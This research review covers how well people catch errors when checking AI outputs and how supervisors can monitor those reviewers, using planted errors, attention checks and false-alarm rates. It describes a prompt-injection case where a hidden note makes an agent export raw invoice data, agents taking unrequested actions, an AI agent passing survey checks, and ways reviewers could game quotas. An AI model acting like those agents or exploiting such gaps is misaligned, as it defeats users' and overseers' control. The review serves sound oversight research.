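Some judgements have no single right answer that a second person could check. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project in which people chose between AI responses. The organisers asked for written reasons for 28 percent of the choices, and auditors graded the reasons. Over the whole project, the organisers removed more than 350 people who had failed several quality or performance checks. This method is imperfect because some people copied and pasted their reasons or seemed to have used AI to write them.

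### Known-answer questions in crowd work

Companies that pay people online to label pictures or texts often mix in questions whose answers they already know. These "gold questions" resemble the planted threats at airports, but they cover every kind of answer, so they can reveal false alarms as well as misses.

*Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito et al., 2020) tested whether people who pass such questions are more accurate afterwards. Workers looked at pictures of cattle. In the easy task they decided whether the membranes that appear during a birth were visible, and in the hard task they decided whether one cow was mounting another. Some workers first had to pass a test of seven or ten pictures from one of the two tasks.

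| Workers | Accuracy on the easy task | Accuracy on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |
| Held the website's badge for certified workers | 94.4% | 52.8% |

Workers who passed a test did better, even when the test came from the other task. Morinaga and colleagues suggest that the tests partly measured how diligently people work. The badge was a much worse guide to performance on the hard task. Most of the groups had only 16 to 40 workers, so a few unusually good or bad workers could have produced much of the difference. The percentages also describe labels that combined three workers' answers, so they are weaker evidence about any individual.

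Hata and colleagues found that workers' early accuracy predicts their final accuracy. Their estimates from each worker's first five tasks were wrong by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 points when they assumed that everyone was average. Each task required about 14 questions and answers, so each prediction used about 70 pieces of work. Other workers had judged all of these by majority vote, which provides more information than a few gold questions would.

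One rule of thumb sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of answers a worker gives, or about 32 questions for 1,000 answers. The rule comes from research on estimating quantities such as prices, as Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. A worker who gets 85 percent right in the long run would usually score between 73 and 97 percent on 32 questions, so the rule gives too few questions for deciding whom to retrain.

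Workers can also learn to recognise reused gold questions, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites evidence that workers can collude to identify them. Hata and colleagues wrote 11,290 different questions to prevent memorisation. But they deliberately made the answers obvious, for example by pairing the words "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Such questions identify workers who don't look at the picture, but they miss those who look and judge poorly.

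### Instructed-response checks in surveys

Survey researchers use an even simpler check called an instructed-response item, in which they tell respondents which answer to choose. Anyone who chooses a different one was probably not reading. Researchers also use statements that almost nobody could truthfully agree with.

People who fail these checks tend to perform worse on other tasks. In *Attention Check Questions in Self-Report Measurement of Math and its Non-Cognitive Factors*, Boada, Salentine and Cirino put four instructed-response items into surveys of 424 students. Students who got these items wrong scored lower on two mathematics tests. In *Can carelessness be captured?* (2019), people who answered surveys more carefully made fewer errors on a reaction-time test in all three samples.

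Passing an instructed-response check is weak evidence that someone will do the real task well. In Zhang and colleagues' study, all 200 workers had done more than 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate of at least 99 percent, yet 62 failed the check. Of the 138 who passed, only 26 judged the summaries with at most an occasional mistake. The check was still useful for removing the worst workers. When those who failed were excluded, agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.41 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

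In *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) tested 386 people online. Participants filled in questionnaires that included improbable statements, then learned by trial and error which of three options paid out most often. On the questionnaires, 85 people gave at least one improbable answer, but only 26 people did no better than chance on the learning task, so at least 59 of the 85 did better than chance. The most suspicious 10 percent of people on each measure overlapped by less than two in five. A second study, with 393 people and a harder task, also found that the two measures mostly identified different people.

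The problem with this kind of check for a supervisor is that attention to one task need not carry over to another. A person might rush through a questionnaire and then concentrate on a game.

The pass mark also matters. In *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*, between 37 and 48 percent of participants in each group missed at least one of six checks. It seems unlikely that so many were careless throughout. When there are few checks, one mistake can exclude a good worker. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that one candidate for labeling hostile comments about immigrants failed because of a single mistake in three checks. Someone who answers 95 percent of such checks correctly has a 14 percent chance of missing at least one in three. Another candidate passed but hardly agreed with the others about which comments were negative (κ = 0.13).

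Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8 percent of a set of standard quality checks, so a good score on such checks does not even show that a person answered.

### Planting items to raise attention

Planted items can also be meant to make people search better. Chen and Howe tried this in a simulation of breast screening. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. In the simulated alternative, only one person first searched each image, and the second reader's time went to catch trials, which were extra images that always contained a target. These raised the target prevalence from 4 to 44 percent. Participants knew about the catch trials and received feedback on them.

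In the first experiment, participants looked for a faint T in visual noise and had to ignore an L. In the second, they looked for blurred discs, which stood for malignant tumours, and had to ignore sharp-edged discs. The table compares the catch-trial method with double screening and gives the odds that each result held, estimated by resampling the data.

| Result with catch trials | Letters | Discs |
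|---|---|---|
| Higher hit rate | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Higher false-alarm rate | 6 to 1 | More than 1,000 to 1 |
| Higher d' | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |
| More liberal criterion | 11 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

Catch trials probably raised the hit rate, but mainly by making people more willing to report a target. They did not convincingly improve d'. With the discs, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent. Chen and Howe concluded that this increase would be too large for real screening and advised against a clinical trial.

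The experiments had only 14 initial searchers each, nearly all of whom tried both methods, and the participants were mostly students. The experiments were too small to rule out a modest improvement in d'. Two earlier studies, one of baggage screeners and one of specialists who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, found that bursts of common targets raised d' and made people more willing to report a target. But the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so Chen and Howe spread their catch trials over the whole session.

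Hettiachchi and colleagues asked crowd workers to draw boxes around all the faces in a picture, and accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. They tried five remedies, including bonuses, higher pay for pictures with many faces and splitting up the work, but only known-answer questions with feedback improved the boxes.

Planted items meant to measure attention should be hard to recognise and rare enough not to change how people work, while items meant to raise attention need to be frequent or come with feedback. Threat image projection is supposed to both measure and raise attention, which makes its scores harder to interpret. If planted targets make reviewers more willing to report a target, their hit rate on planted targets will overstate the share of real targets they would find if none were planted. Hata and colleagues suggest giving fewer known-answer questions to workers who have proved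 reliable. That makes sense when every kind of answer is common, but when targets are rare, removing the planted ones could make a good reviewer miss more real ones.

### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures from most to least direct for a job where targets are rare. The number of planted targets comes from the airport research described earlier, and the other entries are rough judgements.

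| Measure | How directly it shows misses | Items needed per reviewer | Cost | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rechecking a random sample of passed items | Finds real misses | Hundreds or thousands of passed items | High | Hard, except by reporting nearly everything |
| Hidden known-answer items | Shows misses of planted targets | About 100 to 500 planted targets | Moderate to high | Hard if the items are realistic and seldom repeated |
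| Agreement with a second reviewer | Finds only misses the two do not share | Enough items to include dozens of real targets | High | Easy if reviewers see each other's verdicts, otherwise hard |
| Eye tracking | Shows where the reviewer looked | Dozens, plus known targets to explain misses | High | Moderate |
| Time per item | Indirect | Dozens | Very low | Easy |
| Missing and late answers | Indirect | Dozens, if every item needs an answer | Very low | Easy |
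| Instructed-response checks | Show only whether someone reads instructions | A handful, to catch the most careless | Low | Easy |
| Self-reported attention | Depends on self-knowledge and honesty | A few questions | Very low | Very easy |

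## Studies of people who review AI outputs

People who review AI outputs approve most of them and look for occasional errors. The target is a wrong or unsafe output, and a false alarm is the rejection of a correct one. Few experiments have measured both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and their results conflict on whether more false alarms go with more caught errors.

### Checking face matches

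Face-recognition software scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers call it a false positive when the software matches two different people. "False match" is a less confusing name here, because this error is the target that the human reviewer is trying to detect. The reviewer makes a false alarm by rejecting a true match.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well 801 untrained volunteers catch false matches made by four commercial algorithms. They chose pairs of different people whom each algorithm would wrongly match at a lower, medium or higher security setting. Pairs in the lower-security group would pass a threshold that lets through 1 in 1,000 comparisons of different people, but not one that lets through 1 in 10,000. Pairs in the higher-security group would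 pass a threshold that lets through only 1 in 100,000.

Each volunteer saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, made up of three false matches from each security group and three true matches. Volunteers rated how certain they were that the photographs showed the same person or different people. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different". The rates for individual algorithms in the table are calculated from the published d' and c using the earlier formulas.

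| Algorithm | False matches caught, lower security | Medium | Higher | True matches wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 90% | 84% | 37% |
| B | 93% | 89% | 76% | 32% |
| C | 89% | 89% | 71% | 31% |
| D | 90% | 90% | 83% | 32% |
| All | 91.5% | 90% | 79% | 33% |

Misses rose from 8.5 percent at the lower setting to 21 percent at the higher one. (The statement in the article's discussion that detection fell by more than half is a mistake.) At the higher setting, volunteers caught significantly fewer of the false matches made by algorithms B and C than of those made by A and D, although all four were about equally accurate.

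The false-alarm rate stayed the same despite the extra misses, as in the case described earlier where targets become fainter. Volunteers saw the pairs in random order and did not know which setting each came from, so they had no reason to change their cutoff. The false matches had become harder to tell from true ones. The measure c changed by 0.28, about half the 0.57 fall in d', which is what the equal-variance model predicts if people keep the same cutoff. Edakoth and colleagues instead interpret the change in c as a change in response bias.

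Rejecting 33 percent of true matches would be unworkable in most jobs. If one match in 1,000 were false, reviewers would reject about 330 true matches for each false one they saw. Real reviewers would probably reject far fewer. In the experiment, nine of the 12 pairs were false matches, and the true matches were the least similar the researchers could find. Volunteers might also have accepted more pairs if they had seen the algorithm's verdict.

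### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents can send messages, edit files and spend money, and many ask a person for permission first. The request may not give the reviewer enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer sees nothing wrong.

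Eighty volunteers each received 12 requests, half of them unsafe, and each group of 20 saw a different kind of prompt. The d' and c values below come from each group's pooled answers.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions refused | Harmless actions refused | d' | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
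| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

Hits and false alarms rose together. With more information, people became better at telling unsafe actions from harmless ones and also more willing to refuse. A supervisor who saw only the refusals of harmless actions might have thought the more informative prompts had worsened people's judgement.

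The rise in false alarms was only seven more refusals out of 120, which could be chance. The last prompt's estimated advantage over the full log, about 8 percentage points, is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 20 points better to 4 points worse.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or refuse each action allowed 40 percent of the unrequested actions and refused about 6 percent of the necessary ones.

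Another 35 people first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could have forbidden the agent from doing these things, but for 114 of the 140 rules they chose to be asked each time. When the agent asked, they approved 67 percent of the actions they had not asked for. They each received about 11 approval requests instead of 18, so having fewer to answer did not make them more careful.

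Some users stop reviewing and approve everything automatically, which gives them a false-alarm rate of zero but also a detection rate of zero. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do to the files.

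### Checking answers and code

An agent's finished work may be easier to judge than a single request, but people still miss many errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked employees of a large technology firm to check answers that a web-browsing agent had found. In one experiment, 12 people used three summaries of the agent's work. They correctly judged 39 to 65 percent of the wrong answers and 83 to 100 percent of the right ones.

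In a later experiment, another 12 people compared the agent's ordinary record with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Overall accuracy was 73 percent with the ordinary record and 77 percent with the new display. The counts can be reconstructed from the published averages.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary record | 13 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
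| Requirements and assumptions | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The improvement came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Reviewers caught no more errors than before, and when they missed one, they were more confident that the answer was right (4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale). The counts are very small, but they illustrate how a display could reduce false alarms and make reviewers more confident without helping them find errors.

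In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted an error in the agent's code that the automatic tests did not catch. One program, for example, was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

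Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such errors, or 39 percent. In 65 of the 71 cases they checked beyond the required tests, but often only by rerunning an example that could not have revealed the error. In five cases, a participant produced output that exposed the error and did not notice. Confidence was a poor indicator of success, since participants rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they missed the error.

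Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks when they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code, so the gap overstates how well time predicts detection. Participants who resolved the error also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62 percent versus 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading. If so, counting keystrokes would underestimate their attention.

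A recent failure seemed to make people briefly more alert. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task just before had visibly failed its tests, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the hidden error. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the contrast may be exaggerated. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often people "corrected" code that was already right, so the experiment gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate.

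### Deferring to the model

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. This bias should lower both hits and false alarms, as would a stricter criterion or a search that ends too soon.

Deferring to a model can look like successful collaboration. In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations in *Confirmation Bias*. On factual questions, people exchanged fewer messages with the model when they got the answer right (4.5 on average) than when they got it wrong (5.6), and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise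 accepted the model's.

This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody evaluates the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 percent of two-option questions and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 70 percent. The model is right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person defers to the model only when they do not know the answer, they will be right on 40 + 0.6 × 75 = 85 percent of the questions.

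Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 40 percent of the questions and rejects a model's answer only when they know it is wrong. They catch 40 percent of the model's errors and never reject a correct answer. On harder questions, where they know only 5 percent of the answers, they catch 5 percent of the errors and still raise no false alarms. Their false-alarm rate is zero in both cases, so it doesn't show whether they can judge the work.

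The evidence for the strategy is indirect. Nobody asked participants whether they were deferring, and hard questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But the pattern was absent from a second set of questions, about stories too long to read in full in the time available. Hardly anyone could have known those answers without help, so the strategy would have been of little use.

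Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from an invented language. The freelancers saw answers by the older model GPT-4 and knew that it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up.

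The model was right on 75 percent of the questions. The freelancers were right on 73 percent with the suggestions and 74 percent without them, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. Doing research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

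Rejecting more answers would not necessarily have helped. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 192 people discussed similar questions with a weaker model. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, but people who used it without further help were right only 69 percent. They probably rejected more correct answers than wrong ones.

### Why checking becomes costlier to motivate

Even a capable reviewer may not find checking worthwhile. The business-school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that motivating people to check AI outputs becomes more expensive as errors become rarer. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they conclude that an organisation might rationally forgo human review and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

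Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who makes an effort e corrects an error with probability q(e). The share of final outputs that are correct is

1 − p × [1 − q(e)]

The gain in accuracy from checking is therefore proportional to p, the AI's error rate. Suppose that checking an item takes effort worth 50 cents to the reviewer and raises the chance of correcting an error from 0 to 80 percent. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, checking makes the final output 8 percentage points more likely to be correct. A reviewer who cares only about money will check if a correct output earns at least $0.50 / 0.08 = $6.25 more than a wrong one. The difference must be at least $62.50 if the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, and $625 if it is wrong 0.1 percent of the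 time.

Yin and colleagues show that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final outputs avoids this problem, although the required pay may rise more slowly under some rules. Ordinary known-answer questions do not solve it either, because if the AI's suggestions on those questions are usually right, a person who accepts every suggestion will usually pass.

Their solution is to plant errors in a small share of the AI's outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If 5 percent of items contain a planted error, a $12.50 bonus is enough to make the same reviewer check, because 0.05 × 0.8 × $12.50 = $0.50. The cost stays at 50 cents per item however rare the AI's natural errors become.

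The model leaves out false alarms because its reviewers never spoil a correct output. In a job where people only accept or reject outputs, someone who rejected everything would collect every bonus. The model also assumes that reviewers care only about pay and the effort of checking, but many people also care about doing the job well.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found experimentally that people tend to accept AI recommendations if nothing rewards them for checking, even when their own judgement would do better. Bonuses improved results when they targeted the cases where human judgement was most useful, but they also made the work more demanding, and people completed fewer tasks.

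### When a rejection is not clearly a mistake

Whether an AI output is wrong may depend on what the user wanted, whereas a second look at an X-rayed bag usually settles whether it holds a gun. In Yan's experiment, one of the unrequested actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who reviewed each action individually, 30 allowed the call. Yan counts these approvals as misses because the user had not asked for a call, but many people would welcome one. Excluding this action raises the group's hit rate from 60 to 68 percent.

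People's standards can also change while reviewing. One participant in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for all of a website's tuna appetisers, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and decided this was good enough. In another task, the three participants who noticed that an aquarium's prices varied by day each wanted a different calculation. The researchers had planned to classify every judgement as correct or incorrect, then realised that "insufficient information" was a valid answer for some tasks.

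A report counted as a false alarm may be a reasonable query. The best evidence for this comes from a test of AI reviewers in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), which used 65 planted defects in scientific code and 69 changes without a planted defect. GPT models rejected changes without a planted defect 113 times in total, and most of their objections were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests. A supervisor who counted all 113 as errors of judgement would have penalised useful comments. Human reviewers can presumably make such comments too, though the test does not show how often.

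A hit can be equally misleading, because a reviewer may reject a wrong output for a bad reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), another study of AI reviewers, therefore recorded whether each rejection named the actual error. This check matters most for reviewers who reject outputs readily, since someone who rejects half of all outputs at random will catch about half of the errors.

Errors in AI outputs also vary far more than the double jumps on Mackworth's clock did. In the programming experiment, the share of people who resolved the hidden error ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action individually allowed 21 percent of attempts to announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 35 percent of attempts to read private messages. A reviewer's hit rate therefore depends heavily on which errors come up, and a false-alarm rate does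 not show which kinds the reviewer misses.

Finally, reviewers may not know enough to recognise an error. Rest and reminders might help a tired baggage screener, but they will not give a reviewer the missing knowledge. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the hidden programming errors and advanced programmers 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to stop it.

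### The missing correlation

None of these experiments tested whether reviewers who raised more false alarms also caught more errors. The closest result comes from the AI reviewers in the astrophysics project, where the model that detected the most planted defects also rejected the most defect-free changes. That fits the view that false alarms are a sign of scrutiny, but models don't differ from one another in the same ways people do.

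Most of the human experiments were also too small to answer the question. Each person in the study by Hossain and colleagues judged only six harmless actions, so one refusal changed their false-alarm rate by 17 percentage points. The face-matching data are more promising. Each person saw only three true matches, too few to estimate their false-alarm rate well, and this weakens any correlation with hits. But with 801 people, even a correlation of 0.1 would have about an 80 percent chance of being statistically significant. Researchers would need to account for the different pairs that each algorithm's group saw.

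Researchers are only now starting to study other basic questions about AI review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that no earlier study had examined how software developers decide on individual permission requests from coding agents. Research on AI-written medical and legal documents may contain the missing correlation between false-alarm rates and detection, since reviewers in those fields often record both corrections and queries.

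Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they are in much real work. They made up 75 percent of the face pairs, half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues, 39 percent of the actions in Yan's study and 25 percent of the model's answers in the freelancers' experiment. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people would miss more errors and raise fewer false alarms if only one output in 100 or 1,000 were wrong. Participants also didn't have to stay alert through hours of nearly perfect outputs.

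*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, discusses people who audit AI systems for rare but dangerous behaviour. They may be unfamiliar with the code they are checking, and nearly everything they see may be fine, which makes it hard to keep paying attention. The agenda calls for ways to measure and reduce the biases that result from such lopsided data.

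## What false reports could add to the monitoring of AI reviewers

A calculation can show the most a supervisor could learn from the false reports of people who review AI outputs. Suppose the supervisor counts a reviewer's false reports and also plants errors among the outputs. Suppose too that an attentive reviewer catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly reports 2 percent of sound outputs. Assume for now that each verdict is independent of the others, that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones, and that the supervisor knows the reviewer's usual rates.

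### A reviewer who has stopped reading

Someone who approves everything unread raises no false reports, but an attentive reviewer can also have a quiet spell. The chance that an attentive reviewer stays silent on 150 sound outputs is

0.98^150 ≈ 4.8%

The chance that they miss three planted errors in a row is

0.2^3 = 0.8%

Missing one planted error is as much evidence of disengagement as staying silent on about 80 sound outputs. Missing three is therefore stronger evidence than staying silent on 150.

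The supervisor's level of concern should also depend on how common disengagement is. If reviewers are disengaged in 1 percent of sessions, the absence of false reports on 150 sound outputs raises the probability that a reviewer is disengaged to about 17 percent. Three missed planted errors alone raise it to 56 percent, and the two together raise it to 96 percent. False reports are useful here because the supervisor gets them from ordinary work.

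Correct reports also make it less likely that an attentive reviewer will stay silent. If 1 percent of outputs contain a real error, such a reviewer has only a 1.5 percent chance of reporting nothing in 150 outputs. But silence is weak evidence of inattention if the reviewer seldom raises false alarms. Someone who wrongly reports 0.5 percent of sound outputs has a 47 percent chance of raising no false alarms in 150 of them.

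### Lapses on some of the outputs

Suppose the reviewer lapses on 30 percent of items and reports nothing on them. In 1,000 sound outputs, the expected number of false reports falls from 20 to 14. The attentive reviewer's count has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4, so the drop is about 1.4 standard deviations. On 50 planted errors, the expected number of hits falls from 40 (80 percent) to 28 (56 percent). The attentive reviewer's hits have a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 2.8, so this drop is about 4 standard deviations.

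If the supervisor investigated every reviewer with 12 or fewer false reports, they would catch the lapsing reviewer only about 36 percent of the time and needlessly investigate an attentive reviewer about 4 percent of the time. If they instead investigated every reviewer who found 34 or fewer of the 50 planted errors, those rates would be about 97 percent and 3 percent.

The supervisor would need about 9,800 sound outputs for false reports to be as informative as 50 planted errors. Adding the false reports from 1,000 sound outputs to the results from 50 planted errors increases the combined drop only from 4.2 to 4.5 standard deviations. The false reports help more when planted errors are scarce. With 10 planted errors, they increase the drop from 1.9 to 2.3 standard deviations.

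In practice, a supervisor might have to estimate the reviewer's usual rates from an earlier period of the same length, which would shrink the drops from 1.4 and 4.2 standard deviations to about 1.0 and 2.7. Lapses also tend to come in stretches, so three planted errors close together could all fall within one brief distraction.

AI outputs may not be independent either. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that research by AI agents may be more correlated than research by people, because the agents share training data and processes. If the same unusual phrasing appears in many outputs, a reviewer who misunderstands it might raise 20 false reports from a single mistake.

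### Tired, more skilled or reading cleaner outputs

Even a real fall in false reports could have several causes. Each of the changes below would reduce them from 20 to 14 per 1,000 sound outputs. The hit rates for the stricter reviewer and the more skilled reviewer come from the equal-variance model, assuming the more skilled reviewer's criterion (c) does not change.

| What changed | False reports per 1,000 sound outputs | Errors caught |
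|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 80% |
| The reviewer is tired and silently lapses on 30% of items | 14 | 56% |
| The reviewer has become stricter about what to report | 14 | 76% |
| The reviewer has become more skilled | 14 | 84% |
| The batch contains fewer confusing outputs | 14 | 80% |

In the last row, for example, 100 of every 1,000 sound outputs might have been confusing, and the reviewer might have wrongly reported a fifth of them. If a new model writes more clearly and only 70 are confusing, false reports fall from 20 to 14 even though the reviewer has not changed.

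With 50 planted errors, the supervisor could identify the tired reviewer, who would catch about 28. The others would catch 38 to 42, too close to tell apart.

To find out whether the outputs have become cleaner, the supervisor could also plant outputs known to be sound and keep their difficulty constant. British breast screening has tried something similar. Its mammogram readers must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that offers a test of 60 cases twice a year. According to Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, the scheme added an optional set in 2021 because false recalls were increasing. The set covered features that do not need a recall, and 409 readers took part.

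One reviewer would raise too few false alarms on such a set for their rate to be measured, but a team might raise enough. If 20 reviewers each judged 200 known-sound outputs, a fall in their false-alarm rate from 2 to 1.4 percent would reduce the total from 80 to 56, a drop of 2.7 standard deviations. If the rate stayed at 2 percent on the known-sound outputs but fell in ordinary work, the ordinary outputs had probably become cleaner.

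### When reviewers know that silence looks suspicious

Reviewers who learn that filing no reports attracts attention can easily file some. Someone who flags 2 percent of outputs at random, without reading any, will average 20 false reports per 1,000 sound outputs, the same as the attentive reviewer, but will catch only 2 percent of the errors. They could also look more natural by occasionally querying a harmless detail, such as how a figure was rounded.

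Suppose an organisation starts questioning reviewers whose false-alarm rate is below 3 percent. A conscientious reviewer could reach 3 percent by reporting more doubtful outputs, which in the equal-variance model would raise their hit rate from 80 to 84 percent. A less conscientious reviewer could flag an extra 1 percent of outputs at random, leaving their hit rate at 80 percent. The supervisor would see the same number of false reports from both, and colleagues would have to check all of them.

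Breast screening already has minimum recall rates. Carney, Sickles and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying Minimally Acceptable Interpretive Performance Criteria for Screening Mammography*, used expert judgement to set standards for American doctors, including a recall rate of 5 to 12 percent. Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, report that nearly half of the doctors in a national sample fell outside this range. They argue that a low recall rate is bad only if it leads to low cancer detection, and recommend measuring detection directly. This seems better for AI review too, since reviewers can meet a minimum number of reports without finding any real problems.

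A maximum can do harm even if nobody cheats. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues asked five experienced radiologists to read the same 200 mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer, in three sessions at least two months apart. The radiologists could first recall as many cases as they liked, then at most 30, and finally at most 20. Between the first and last sessions, the median false-alarm rate fell from 19 to 5 percent and the median hit rate from 80 to 55 percent. The d' calculated from these medians hardly changed (1.7 and 1.8), which suggests that the limit mainly made the radiologists stricter. A manager who rewarded them for fewer false alarms would have rewarded them even though they missed more cancers.

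### Are planted errors as hard as real ones?

As at airports, planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two using 12 AI models that reviewed code for computer chips. For each of 42 designs, the models judged one version with a real error made by an AI code generator and another with a planted error, such as a swapped operator. They missed 28 of 504 real errors but only 9 of 504 planted ones. They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both conditions.

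The gap was larger in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested an automated system for checking a model's answers to questions about databases. The system withheld every planted error of the kinds that fixed rules could detect, and 70 to 90 percent of the kinds that needed an AI judge. It withheld only 44 percent of the wrong answers the model itself had produced. Since it also withheld more than a third of the correct answers used for comparison, it was not much better than chance at telling real errors from correct answers.

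People also seem to find planted errors easier to fix. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in a programming course who used AI to write code. If the code was correct, the software planted a bug in it. Students whose first piece of code had a planted bug resolved the problem at the first attempt 90 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for natural bugs. Among students who edited the code themselves, the median repair changed 4 characters for a planted bug and 24 for a natural one.

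This is weak evidence about detection, because the students could test whether the code worked. The researchers also warn against treating the gap as a difference in difficulty. The software planted bugs only after a student had described the task well enough to get correct code, while many natural bugs came from poor descriptions.

Planted errors can also differ in kind from real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compared planted faults in data-processing systems with 10 real incidents. Almost all the real incidents were logic mistakes that produced no error message, and they shared no fault category with the planted ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in research papers. The first attempts were so basic that AI models easily found them, and making good ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. A reviewer who checks only what is on the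 page may not notice a missing explanation.

Carefully planted errors can look real. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), programmers with more than five years of experience could not reliably tell AI-planted bugs from natural ones. *WitnessGym* (2026) reports a similar result with AI judges, which compared 700 planted bugs with 700 from the history of real software. But a bug can look natural and still be easier to find than the errors an AI system usually makes.

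Easy planted errors are better than harder ones for detecting lapses. If an attentive reviewer catches 95 percent of the easy errors, lapses on 30 percent of items would lower the expected number of hits on 50 planted errors by about 9 standard deviations, compared with 4 for the harder errors. But a reviewer who skims every output might still catch the easy errors and miss the subtle ones, so a supervisor who wants to detect both lapses and skimming needs to plant both easy and subtle errors.

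### Errors that survive training for approval

AI developers often train models to produce outputs that people rate highly. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors that remain after such training tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect AI agents to make mistakes unlike human ones. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the AI system being tested. Planting typical human errors would not show whether reviewers notice mistakes of this kind.

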